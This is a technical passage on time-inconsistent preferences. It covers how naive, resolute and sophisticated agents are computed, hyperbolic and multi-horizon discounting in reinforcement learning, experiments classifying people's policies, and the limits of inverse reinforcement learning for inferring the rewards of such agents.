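A resolute agent has no membership at time 0, so it buys one. At time 1 it has a membership, so it exercises. A naive agent treats every moment as time 0, so it uses only the first column. It buys a membership and then goes home.

With the table, a naive agent doesn't have to replan at each step, because the first column already contains the naive action for every state. A program that cannot tabulate all the states, such as one that plays chess by searching from the current position, has to replan at every move.

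With S states, A actions and runs of at most H steps, filling the table takes about H·A·S² multiplications, because each entry requires an average over up to S next states for each action. An exponential discounter needs only one column, which takes about A·S² multiplications.

If runs have no fixed limit, the algorithm has to ignore everything after some cutoff. Suppose rewards are at most 1 in size, each step has at least a 1% chance of ending the run, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Rewards after step 340 then change the first self's value by less than 0.01, so a table with 340 columns is accurate enough for most purposes.

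An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can learn the table from experience. Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With the clock in the state, the target is d(t)·R plus the best value at time t+1. The clock doesn't affect what an action does, so a single transition can update the estimates for every clock reading. Q-learning's usual convergence guarantee applies because an MDP with a clock is still an MDP.

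### Sophisticated policies

To find a sophisticated policy when runs have a last step, an algorithm works backwards and stores the chosen action in each state, together with the value of what follows under each earlier self's weights. In state s it does two things:

1. It chooses the action that maximises E[R + V_1(s′)], where V_1 is the stored value of what the later selves will actually do.
2. For each n up to H, it computes V_n(s) = E[d(n)·R + V_{n+1}(s′)] for the chosen action, so that earlier selves can use these values.

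The first part takes about A·S² multiplications in total and the second about H·S². A sophisticated policy can take less computation than a resolute one, because the algorithm optimises once per state instead of once per state for each clock reading. With 100 states, 10 actions and runs of up to 50 steps, the sophisticated policy takes about 600,000 multiplications and the resolute one about 5 million.

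With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the algorithm needs to store only one number per state. Let U(s) be the value of what the agent will do from s, discounted by δ alone. The agent chooses the action that maximises E[R + βδ·U(s′)], and the algorithm then sets U(s) = E[R + δ·U(s′)] for that action. For the film coupon, U is the value of the film the agent will eventually see, which is 13 on the fourth Saturday, then 8, 5 and 3 working back to the first. The stored values leave out the extra factor β because it applies only when the agent chooses an action.

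If runs have no last step, the algorithm has to start from an arbitrary cutoff, and the result can depend on that cutoff, as it does in Tempt.

In continuous time there are infinitely many earlier selves, so the stored values become an infinite family of equations. *Me, myself and I* derives such a family and shows that every equilibrium, as the paper defines it, corresponds to a solution. An algorithm that finds every solution therefore finds every equilibrium.

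### Variance as a source of inconsistency

Investors often want a high average return with a low variance, and this preference can be time-inconsistent even without discounting. Suppose an agent values a plan at the mean of its final wealth minus a quarter of the variance. It starts with nothing and can accept or decline a bet on a fair coin that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If it wins, it may give away 4 of the 10.

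| Plan | Mean | Variance | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, keep 10 after heads | 5 | 25 | −1.25 |
| Accept, keep 6 after heads | 3 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, the agent wants to give away 4 if the coin lands heads, because this brings the two possible outcomes closer together. Once the coin has landed heads, no uncertainty remains, so the agent prefers 10 to 6. It has learned how the coin fell, but its plan already covered that case.

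A resolute agent accepts the bet and gives away 4 if it wins. A naive agent accepts with the same plan but keeps all 10 if it wins. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would keep the 10, so it declines. The resolute agent's plan looks odd because it gives up money to reduce variance. Critics of mean-variance preferences could reasonably blame this on the preferences rather than on resoluteness.

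A clock is not enough to compute the resolute policy here. What the first self wants after heads depends on what would have happened after tails. If tails also paid 10, it would want to keep the whole prize. Li and Ng introduced a way round this in 2000. Let X be final wealth and c the penalty on variance, here 1/4. The value of a plan is

E[X] − c·E[X²] + c·(E[X])².

Only the last term is hard to optimise, because it squares an average. (E[X])² is the maximum of 2m·E[X] − m² over all numbers m, reached at m = E[X]. One can therefore fix m, use ordinary methods to find the policy that maximises the expected value of X − cX² + 2cmX, subtract cm² from that maximum, and then search for the m that gives the highest result. With m = 3, keeping 6 after heads scores 6 − 9 + 9 = 6, and keeping 10 scores 10 − 25 + 15 = 0, so the method finds the resolute plan.

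Lesmana and Pun write that Wang and Zhou adapted this method to reinforcement learning in 2020, but that it is hard to extend to other kinds of inconsistency, such as preferences that depend on the agent's current state.

The sophisticated policy needs a different decomposition, which splits the variance of final wealth into the average variance that will remain after the next step and the variance of the next self's expected wealth. The next self considers only the first part, because the second is already settled when it chooses. The present self's value for any action is therefore the average of the next self's value, minus c times the second part. The sophisticated agent correctly predicts that accepting the bet is worth 5 − 25/4 = −1.25.

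### Backward policy iteration

Lesmana and Pun generalise this correction to a wide class of preferences over a fixed number of steps. Rewards may have different values for different selves, and the value of a plan may include a non-linear function of the expected final state. Their Q-function satisfies

Q_t = immediate reward + E[Q_{t+1}] − correction.

The correction is the value the next self assigns to everything that follows, minus the value the present self assigns to it. For the plan to exercise at the gym, the next self's value is −1 and the first self's is 2, so the correction is −3. Buying and exercising is therefore worth −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 to the first self, as before.

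Backward policy iteration starts with any policy and sweeps from the last step to the first. At each step and in each state, it evaluates the available actions, assuming that the agent will follow the policy just updated for later steps. It switches to a strictly better action if there is one and otherwise keeps the current action. It repeats the sweep until the policy stops changing.

Lesmana and Pun prove that with finitely many states and actions, the algorithm stops after finitely many sweeps and the final policy is sophisticated. They compare the values that successive policies give to the selves at each step, starting from the last step. At the latest step where the values differ, the new policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, though selves at earlier steps may do worse. The algorithm therefore never returns to an earlier policy, so it must eventually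 stop.

If each update chooses the best available action, the first sweep is backward induction and the second changes nothing. Ordinary policy iteration evaluates each action using the previous sweep's policy for later steps, so it may need as many sweeps as there are steps. The more general algorithm is useful when the best action is too hard to find and the agent can only look for small improvements. It then reaches a policy from which no self can gain by a small change of action, though a large change might still help.

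Each self must keep its current action when there is a tie, or the sweeps might never settle. If the indifferent later self in Crossroads switched its choice from sweep to sweep, the first self's value for going on would keep changing too. Relying on this rule is a weakness when an agent learns from samples, because random errors in its estimates can make either of two equally good actions look better.

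The generality also requires a lot of memory. If a reward's value may depend on the time and state of the self evaluating it, the table needs up to 17 billion entries for a problem with 100 steps, 100 states and 10 actions. If weights depend only on delay, the table can instead store the expected reward at each delay for every state and time, which takes about half a million entries. Lesmana and Pun replace the full table with approximations in their learning algorithms, but their convergence proofs concern exact evaluation.

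One argument for preferring sophisticated plans to precommitted (resolute) ones is that a random environment may develop differently from what the agent anticipated. This argument is weak if the agent's model is correct, since a resolute policy already specifies what to do after every possible history. If the model is wrong, a sophisticated policy computed from it may be wrong too. A stronger argument is that an agent that reassesses a sophisticated plan later will still choose to follow it, without needing a commitment device.

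### The portfolio test

Lesmana and Pun tested a learning version of the algorithm on a simulated investor. The investor starts with wealth of 1 and divides it between a risky asset and a safe one at each of 100 steps in a year, maximising the mean of final wealth minus 0.6 times its variance. The safe asset returns 2% a year. The risky asset has a volatility of 30% and an average return of 20% in one simulated market and −20% in another.

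In this problem the sophisticated investor puts the same amount into the risky asset however wealthy it is. At the last step that amount is the asset's expected excess return divided by 1.2 times its variance, or 0.18/(1.2 × 0.09), which is about 1.67. The investor therefore borrows to buy more of the asset than its wealth would cover. In the falling market, the amount is about −2.04, so it sells the asset short. (Lesmana and Pun's printed formula squares the excess return, which would reduce the 1.67 to 0.003, but their algorithm's own update rules give the formula without the square.)

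| Average return of the risky asset | Predicted mean and standard deviation of the investor's return | Reported after training |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32% and 50% | 35% and 50% |
| −20% | 47% and 61% | 45% and 60% |

The reported results agree well with the corrected formula's predictions. The investor's returns levelled off after about 1,000 of the 5,000 training episodes, and its policy reached the correct amount after about 2,000.

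The test was easy, however, because the algorithm was given the exact form of the value function and had to estimate only the asset's average return and variance. Its initial estimates were close to the true values, and it learned values only for the last step, then calculated the earlier ones by formula. The test shows that the algorithm can find an equilibrium, but Lesmana and Pun did not compare the sophisticated investor with a naive or precommitted one, so it does not show whether an investor should want the equilibrium policy.

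It is less clear which kind of policy earlier learning methods find. Lesmana and Pun point out that Evans and colleagues added sophistication to a method for learning precommitted plans but did not show that the result is an equilibrium. Tamar and Mannor's algorithms for variance use recursions similar to Lesmana and Pun's, but they adjust the parameters of a randomised policy, so it is hard to tell how they relate to an equilibrium.

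### Hyperbolic discounting as an average

Researchers once thought that hyperbolic discounting was incompatible with algorithms like Q-learning, which update a value from the next state's value. A mathematical identity provides a way to combine them:

1/(1+kt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)·γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k)·γ^(1/k − 1).

The weights w(γ) add up to 1, so hyperbolic discounting is an average of exponential discounting at different rates, and the hyperbolic value of any fixed policy is the same average of its exponential values. When k = 1, every γ between 0 and 1 has equal weight, and the identity holds because the integral of γ^t from 0 to 1 is 1/(t+1). For buying a membership and exercising, the exponential value is −1 − 16γ + 30γ², and its average over γ is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1.

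*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) takes an identity from a 1998 paper by Sozou, who used it to explain why animals might discount hyperbolically. If an agent's chance of surviving each step is a known constant γ, its chance of surviving t steps is γ^t. If the agent doesn't know γ, its chance of surviving t steps is the average of γ^t over its beliefs about γ, and for a suitable prior that average is exactly the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1+kt).

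This explanation justifies hyperbolic weights at the start, but not preference reversals. Surviving a step is evidence that the risk is low, so the agent should lower its estimate of the risk. With k = 1, its chance of surviving one step is 1/2 and of surviving two is 1/3, so after it survives the first, its chance of surviving the second is 2/3. An agent at the gym that reasons this way values exercise at −16 + 30 × 2/3 = 4, and exercises. Its updated weights are proportional to the weights it originally gave the same dates, so it acts like a resolute hyperbolic discounter. The reversal occurs only if the agent forgets at every step that it has survived so far.

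### What an agent with many discount factors does

Fedus and colleagues propose learning many Q-values at once, each with its own γ, and combining them into an approximately hyperbolic Q-value. Kurth-Nelson and Redish had modelled animal choice similarly in 2009, with a set of simple learners that each had a different discount factor and voted on what to do. Fedus and colleagues use a neural network that learns all the Q-values from a shared representation. Lesmana and Pun say it is unknown in what sense such agents' policies are optimal.

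The answer depends on which later actions each Q-value is based on. In standard Q-learning, the Q-value for a given γ is calculated as if the agent will later do whatever is best for that γ. At the gym, this means that a member exercises if γ is above 16/30 and goes home otherwise. Averaged over all γ, a membership appears to be worth about 2.76 to the first self, but under the hyperbolic weights any single plan is worth at most 2 from that point. The average is higher because it combines the benefits of exercise at high γ with the avoidance of effort at low γ, and no single plan provides both.

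When the membership costs 1, this agent behaves like a naive one: it buys the membership, then goes home because the average value of exercising is −1. If the membership costs 2.5 instead, buying it and exercising is worth −2.5 − 8 + 10 = −0.5 at the start, so resolute, naive and sophisticated agents all go home at once. The agent with many Q-values estimates the value of buying as about −2.5 + 2.76 = 0.26, so it buys the membership and then goes home, losing 2.5. An agent that combines separately learned Q-values in this way is therefore not, in general, naive, sophisticated or resolute. It can be even more optimistic than a naive agent, because an average of best values is never lower than the best average value.

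A small change to the learning rule removes this problem. Each Q-value is updated on the assumption that the agent will later follow the combined policy, even if a different policy would be optimal for that Q-value's own γ. The Q-values then all measure the same behaviour, and their average is its true hyperbolic value. If learning converges to a policy that always takes the action with the highest average, that policy is sophisticated by definition. In the gym example, every Q-value would come to reflect the fact that a member goes home, so the agent would not buy a membership at any positive price. The change doesn't guarantee that learning will converge, for the same reasons that policy iteration may not.

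Fedus and colleagues also found that learning several Q-values at once often improved Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, on Atari games. They describe this benefit as independent of hyperbolic discounting. The result is evidence that predicting rewards over several horizons helps an agent learn, not that an agent benefits from hyperbolic preferences.

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) train an agent to choose, in each state, how much weight to give each discount factor. They first show that the best single factor depends on the task. When an agent had to collect 40 rewards on a grid, a γ of about 0.94 worked best if the rewards were in tight clusters, and 0.97 if they were more scattered.

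They then gave their agent three grid tasks in succession, for 4,000 episodes each. Its score stayed between 36 and 40 out of 40, comparable to the score with the best single discount factor for each task. In the last task, the agent always learned to reach a large reward before the reward disappeared, but it collected the small ones less consistently. In four runs, it gave most weight to one of the three best discount factors for that task, but in five others it favoured worse ones. Samiei and colleagues acknowledge that they need more runs and comparisons with other adaptive methods.

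Each of this agent's Q-values evaluates the combined policy, as those of a sophisticated hyperbolic agent would. But the weights vary from state to state, and the agent adjusts them to predict its total undiscounted reward. This objective is time-consistent, so the resolute, naive and sophisticated policies for it coincide. The agent uses several discount factors to help it learn, not because it prefers sooner rewards.

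## Inferring from behaviour which policy an agent follows and what it wants

The algorithms described so far compute an agent's actions from its rewards. An observer often has to work in the other direction, inferring from someone's actions what he values and how he deals with his changing preferences. These two questions are hard to separate. Someone who never joins a gym may not care about fitness, or he may care a great deal but know that he wouldn't go.

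### Two experiments with risky choices

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, tried to find out how many people follow each policy. Their subjects' preferences could reverse because of attitudes to risk, not because of delay. In one problem, a student can either take a lottery with a 25% chance of £31 and a 75% chance of £1, or go on. If she goes on, she has a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of getting to choose between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £50.

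Many people would take the certain £30 over the gamble, yet prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. Seen from the start, going on and then gambling gives a 20% chance of £50, while going on and then taking the £30 gives a 25% chance of £30. Suppose a student ranks the initial lottery between these two.

- If she is naive, she goes on, planning to gamble, but takes the £30 if she reaches the choice. The initial lottery would have paid £1 more whatever happened.
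- If she is resolute, she goes on and gambles.
- If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would take the £30, so she takes the initial lottery.

Hey and Lotito had 50 students at the University of York play three versions of this problem and nine related ones, and also bid for the right to play each of the twelve. In each group of five, the highest bidder for a randomly chosen problem paid the second-highest bid to play it, which gave everyone a reason to bid what the problem was worth to them.

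A naive student and a resolute one both expect to gamble, so they make the same bid and the same first move. They differ only in their choice between the £30 and the gamble. A sophisticated student differs from both in her bid and her first move. Asking students for their plans would not have worked as well because, as Hey and Lotito point out, a student has no incentive to report her plan honestly unless she must carry it out, and that requirement would precommit her.

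People who answer the same question twice give different answers 25–35% of the time, so one problem is not enough to classify anyone. Hey and Lotito therefore fitted naive, resolute and sophisticated models, each with random errors, to each student's 24 decisions and bids. The naive model fitted best for 25 students, the resolute model for 20 and the sophisticated model for 5. Some of these students may have had no inconsistency to deal with. Expected utility theory rules out such inconsistency, and only 28 students had preferences that clearly departed from it. Among those 28, the naive model fitted best for 15, the resolute model for 12 and the sophisticated model for 1.

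The classifications behind these totals are quite uncertain. For one student whom Hey and Lotito count as naive, the log-likelihoods of the naive, resolute and sophisticated models were −0.500, −0.547 and −0.542. If the three types are assumed equally likely beforehand, the probability that this student was naive is 34%, barely higher than the probability of either other type.

In a follow-up, *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) gave 71 subjects in Rome a simpler task. Each subject divided €40 between left and right. A random draw selected one side, and she divided the money on that side between two further options. A second draw selected one of these, and the money on it was her payoff for the round. Each subject played 27 rounds with different probabilities and received the payoff from one of them. Hey and Panaccione also allowed for myopic subjects, who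 treat the first division as if it were the last.

They calculated what each kind of agent would do, given a particular attitude to risk. The amounts below are for a round where the probability of left is 60% at first and 80% after that.

| Kind | First amount on left | Second amount on left | Second amount as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
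| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |

As in the earlier experiment, naive and resolute subjects start in the same way, and only the later choice separates them.

This time the resolute model fitted best for 39 subjects, the sophisticated model for 16, the naive for 9 and the myopic for 7. But for 35 subjects, no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5% level. Of the remaining 36, 61% were resolute and 6% naive.

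Hey and Panaccione tested their method on simulated subjects with typical preferences. It correctly classified all the naive and resolute subjects and 97% of the sophisticated ones, but misclassified 30% of the myopic ones. The method assumes that everyone is one of these four kinds and makes random errors. Real subjects may use simpler rules. For example, someone who just divides her money in proportion to the probabilities behaves exactly like someone with logarithmic utility and no inconsistency.

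The share of naive subjects fell from half in York to an eighth in Rome, so the share evidently depends on the task or the method. Hey and Lotito suggest their students had time to work out a plan and see its merits, because they had to spend 15 minutes on each set of four problems. Hey and Panaccione were also surprised to find so many resolute subjects, and thought their software, if anything, discouraged resolute choice.

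We can infer little from either experiment about how many people resist immediate temptation, because keeping to a plan about lotteries for a minute takes less self-control than exercising. The experiments also can't show why resolute subjects kept to their plans. The subjects may have been guided by the plan, as McClennen's agent is, or still have cared about the risks they had already borne, as does the mother in Machina's example, who has one treat for two children.

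### Measuring foresight

*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) measures naivety by comparing what a person expects to do with what she does. Participants could earn a prize on each of ten days by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, Le Yaouanq found the probability at which each participant would value a random draw for the prize as much as the chance to earn it by logging in. This probability measures how often she expects to remember. If it is 90% and she logs in on six days, she has overestimated herself by 30 percentage points.

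Le Yaouanq classifies 56% of the participants as naive, 29% as sophisticated and 15% as pessimistic. Most were partly aware that they would forget. The method can therefore detect partial naivety, without assuming a particular discount function. But over only ten days, someone who correctly expects to remember 80% of the time has about a 30% chance of logging in on exactly eight, so a small error in a participant's prediction is weak evidence of naivety or pessimism.

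Forgetting is also different from giving in to temptation. Le Yaouanq chose to study forgetting partly because everyone wants the prize. If he had asked people to commit to a healthy meal, some might have refused because they were unsure what they would want, and their refusal would have looked like naivety.

His measure separates people who predict their own behaviour correctly from people who don't. It therefore classifies a resolute person who expects to exercise, and does, as sophisticated, along with anyone whose preferences never change. Telling these people apart requires evidence of what they would prefer to do at the gym if they had no plan.

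### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It requires a model of how an agent with given rewards acts. Most such models assume that the agent discounts exponentially and chooses the best action, apart from random errors. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) object that people's mistakes are often systematic. If someone smokes every day but wishes he could quit, a model can predict his smoking well and still be wrong about what he values.

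Their agents discount hyperbolically and choose actions by a softmax rule, so the probability of an action is proportional to e^(α × value). When α is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when α is large it almost always takes the action it values most. To value an action, the agent has to forecast its later choices. When a naive agent forecasts its choice d steps from now, it still measures delay from today, so it starts counting at d. A sophisticated agent measures delay from the time of the later choice, as its later self will, so it starts at 0. In the program the two agents differ in only one argument, and both start at 0 when they actually choose.

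In the main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café along the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, where she stops and eats donuts. If she had wanted donuts all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut shop.

Suppose a donut gives a reward of 8 followed by −8 one step later, while the café gives a reward of c. The nearer donut shop is two steps from the start and the other is three. The café is two steps past the second shop, so it is five steps from the start by the short route and seven by the long one. With k = 1, Alice sets out for the café if c/6 > 8/3 − 8/4, which means c > 4. At the door of the second shop, she gives in if 8 − 8/2 > c/3, which means c < 12. If she is naive, we can infer from her walk that she values the café more than the donuts, whose rewards add up to 0, but not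 enough to resist them. From Beth's detour, we can infer that c is between about 5.3 and 12. If it were lower, she would go to the nearer donut shop, and if it were higher, she could safely take the short route.

Evans and colleagues put a prior over rewards, beliefs, k, α and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent, then update it on the observed actions. Other explanations therefore remain possible. Alice may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, and Beth may have taken the longer route to reach a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

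In another example, the observer sees someone go to the donut shop twice and to the café once, taking a route to the café that avoids temptation. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. Using a model without time inconsistency, the observer would conclude that the person prefers donuts and that the trip to the café was an error.

Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's. In the example with three trips, 54% of 50 subjects thought that the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to both the model's 59% and an even split. Another 120 subjects, who had already seen the person go to the café twice and knew that she was well informed, rated temptation as the best explanation of walks like Alice's and Beth's. Without that background, people favoured false beliefs or ordinary preferences, as the model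 did. The experiments show that the model reasons somewhat as people do, but not that its conclusions are true. Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement.

### What a wrong assumption does

The gym example shows how much inferences about rewards depend on the kind of agent the observer assumes. Suppose the observer knows that membership costs 1 and exercise costs 16, but not how much the agent enjoys being fit. If the agent makes no errors, its behaviour implies the following about that reward. The first three columns use hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

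| Behaviour | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Exponential, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home at once | Below 27 | Below 27 | Below 32 | Below about 19 |
| Buys, then goes home | 27 to 32 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Buys and exercises | Above 32 | Above 27 | Above 32 | Above about 19 |

A sophisticated agent whose reward for being fit is 30 goes home at once. An observer who assumes the agent is naive concludes that the reward is below 27, and one who assumes the agent discounts exponentially concludes that the reward is below 19. Both underestimate how much the agent wants to be fit.

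An observer who sees the agent buy the membership and go home must either give up the exponential model or attribute this behaviour to random error. If she attributes it to error, she may predict that the agent will sometimes make the opposite mistake, but a naive agent with these rewards would go home every time.

### Softmax versions of the three policies

Skalse and Abate define softmax versions of all three policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the resolute, naive or sophisticated Q-function. With α = 1 and two options at each point, the gym gives these probabilities.

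| Choice | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Exercising after buying one | 88% | 27% | 27% |

As in the experiments, the first choice distinguishes the sophisticated agent from the naive and resolute ones, and the later choice distinguishes the resolute agent from the naive one.

Under the softmax rule, Skalse and Abate's sophisticated agent makes random errors but doesn't expect to make any later, because its Q-function is calculated as if later selves always choose their best actions. It predicts that it would go home from the gym, although it would exercise there 27% of the time. The kind of agent that Evans and colleagues describe takes these errors into account. Its first self therefore values buying at −1 + 0.27 × 2, or about −0.46, and buys 39% of the time.

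A resolute softmax agent also chooses more randomly as a run goes on. Its first self gives later rewards less weight, which shrinks the differences between Q-values. It chooses a reward of 10 over one of 8 with 88% probability at the start, but only 55% nine steps later. This also happens under exponential discounting, so the naive, sophisticated and resolute softmax policies differ in that case, although the exact policies are the same. Dividing the resolute Q-function by the weight the first self gives the current step would remove the problem.

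### What unlimited data reveal

Skalse and Abate ask how much an observer with unlimited data could learn about an agent's rewards. The observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount function, α, the kind of agent, and how often the agent takes each action in each state. Every run ends within a fixed number of steps.

Random errors in an agent's choices help an observer infer what it wants. An agent that always takes its best action reveals only which action is best. With a softmax agent, the ratio of two actions' probabilities is e raised to α times the difference between their Q-values, so the observer can work out that difference, but not the overall level of the Q-values in a state, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

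It follows that two reward functions give the same naive softmax policy exactly when their naive Q-functions satisfy

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The same holds for sophisticated policies and Q-functions. Skalse and Abate also prove that every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, so the data leave at least one number undetermined for each state. They have no equally exact result for resolute agents, because resolute policies can depend on the time.

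Under exponential discounting, this ambiguity is known as potential shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ produces an equivalent reward function. Other discount functions have no such simple formula, but one can construct the new rewards by working backwards from the end of the run.

This ambiguity does not matter for predicting the same agent in the same environment, but it does matter if the observer wants to use the inferred rewards with a different discount function, for instance to advise someone on what would be best for him in the long run. Suppose an agent chooses once between a reward of 5 now and one of 6 two steps later. The table compares these rewards with a version that adds 3 to the immediate reward and 9 to the delayed one.

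| Rewards | Hyperbolic values, k = 1 | Exponential values, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 now or 6 later | 5 and 2 | 5 and 4.86 |
| 8 now or 15 later | 8 and 5 | 8 and 12.15 |

The hyperbolic agent values an extra 9 in two steps at 9/3 = 3, the same as an extra 3 now. Adding both rewards leaves the difference between the options at 3, so the agent's choice probabilities don't change, whether it is naive, sophisticated or resolute. The exponential agent values the additions at 7.29 and 3, so it takes the immediate reward in the original version and waits in the other. An observer can't tell which pair of rewards the hyperbolic agent has, however long she watches it make this choice, so she can't tell what an exponential discounter with the same rewards ought to do.

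Skalse and Abate generalise this example in two theorems. Both say that, for any reward function, there is another that gives the same softmax behaviour under the agent's discount function but different behaviour under some other discount function. They hold whichever of the three kinds the observed agent is, and whichever kind the observer wants to predict. The theorems differ in their conditions:

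- If the two discount functions differ at any delay that could occur with the given number of states, the result holds in at least one environment.
- If they give different weights to a reward one step away, the result holds in every environment where the agent's choice can affect the chance of reaching some non-terminal state.

The gym meets the second condition, since the agent chooses whether to become a member. Suppose we add 15 to the reward for buying a membership and subtract 30 from the reward for each option that follows, exercising or going home. At a delay of one step, the hyperbolic agent discounts the loss of 30 to 15, which cancels the gain, so it behaves as before. Before the change, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 would buy the membership and exercise, for a value of 8.9. After the change, that plan is worth 8.9 + 15 − 27 = −3.1, so the agent goes home at once.

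Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning alone may be insufficient to capture the preferences of people who don't discount exponentially. Their theorems establish this for an observer who plans with a different discount function from the agent's. But they apply equally if the agent discounts exponentially with γ = 0.8 and the observer plans with γ = 0.9, so time inconsistency is not the source of the ambiguity, though it makes the ambiguity harder to avoid. An adviser to an exponential discounter can use the client's own discount function, and every self will agree with the advice. If the client discounts hyperbolically, the adviser has to decide which self to serve, and may want to use a discount function that none of them has.

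### The same discount function, another kind of agent

The two theorems don't cover an observer who keeps the discount function but changes the kind of agent. For example, she might watch a naive person and want to know what he would do if he understood himself better. The gym example shows that this can be impossible too. We can compare the original rewards with a version where joining brings a bonus of 1, exercise has a reward of 2, and the after-effects have a reward of −6.

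| | Original gym | Gym with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Joining, exercising, after-effects | −1, −16, 30 | 1, 2, −6 |
| Naive value of joining at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Naive value of exercising once a member | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated agent | Doesn't join | Joins, then goes home |
| Resolute agent | Joins and exercises | Joins, then goes home |

Going home is worth 0 at both points in either version, so a naive softmax agent has the same choice probabilities in both. An agent that joins and then goes home has abandoned its plan in the original version, but in the other it joined for the bonus and never intended to exercise. Even with unlimited data and a known discount function, the observer can't tell whether the agent's preferences reversed.

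In practice she would rule out the second version because she knows that gyms charge for membership and exercise is tiring. This is prior knowledge about rewards, which Evans and colleagues make explicit in their priors.

### Data from several environments

These results concern behaviour in a single environment. An observer who sees the same agent in other environments may be able to rule out some of the alternatives. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) on combining information from several environments, but that work assumes exponential discounting.

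The choice between 5 now and 6 later suggests that the idea also works for other discount functions. Suppose the observer also sees the hyperbolic agent choose when the delayed reward arrives after one step instead of two. With the original rewards, the options are then worth 5 and 3, a difference of 2. With the altered rewards, they are worth 8 and 7.5, a difference of 0.5. If α = 1, the agent takes the immediate reward 88% of the time with the original rewards and 62% with the altered ones. If u is the immediate reward and v the delayed one, the observer can infer from the two choices that u − v/3 = 3 and u − v/2 = 2, which gives u = 5 and v = 6.

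If the observer knows that discounting is hyperbolic but doesn't know k, one more choice is enough to determine it. With a delay of three steps, the difference is 3.5. Moving the delayed reward from one step away to two raised the difference by 1, and moving it from two steps to three raised it by 0.5. The ratio of these changes is (1 + 3k)/(1 + k), which equals the observed value of 2 only if k = 1.

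If she knows nothing about the shape of the discount function, however, each new delay adds both an equation and an unknown weight. More delays alone will not determine the rewards, so she needs some rewards whose size she already knows. Economists usually address this by offering sums of money and assuming they know how much the money is worth to the subject when it arrives.

To find out whether an agent is naive, resolute or sophisticated, the observer also needs environments where an earlier choice affects a later temptation. In the choices above, the agent decides only once, at the start, so all three kinds behave identically. The gym example would distinguish them if the observer already knew the rewards. Combining both kinds of environment might reveal both the rewards and the kind of agent, provided that these stay the same across environments. People who are resolute about lotteries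 and naive about exercise would not meet this condition.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop a different assumption, that the observed person already knows how to act well. They study a learner and assume either that it has no regret, which roughly means that its average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero, or that it converges to an optimal softmax policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the learner's rewards and show that others can have none. A naive agent that pays for a new gym membership every month and never exercises doesn't fit either assumption if "best" means best in the long run, because it keeps making the same mistake.
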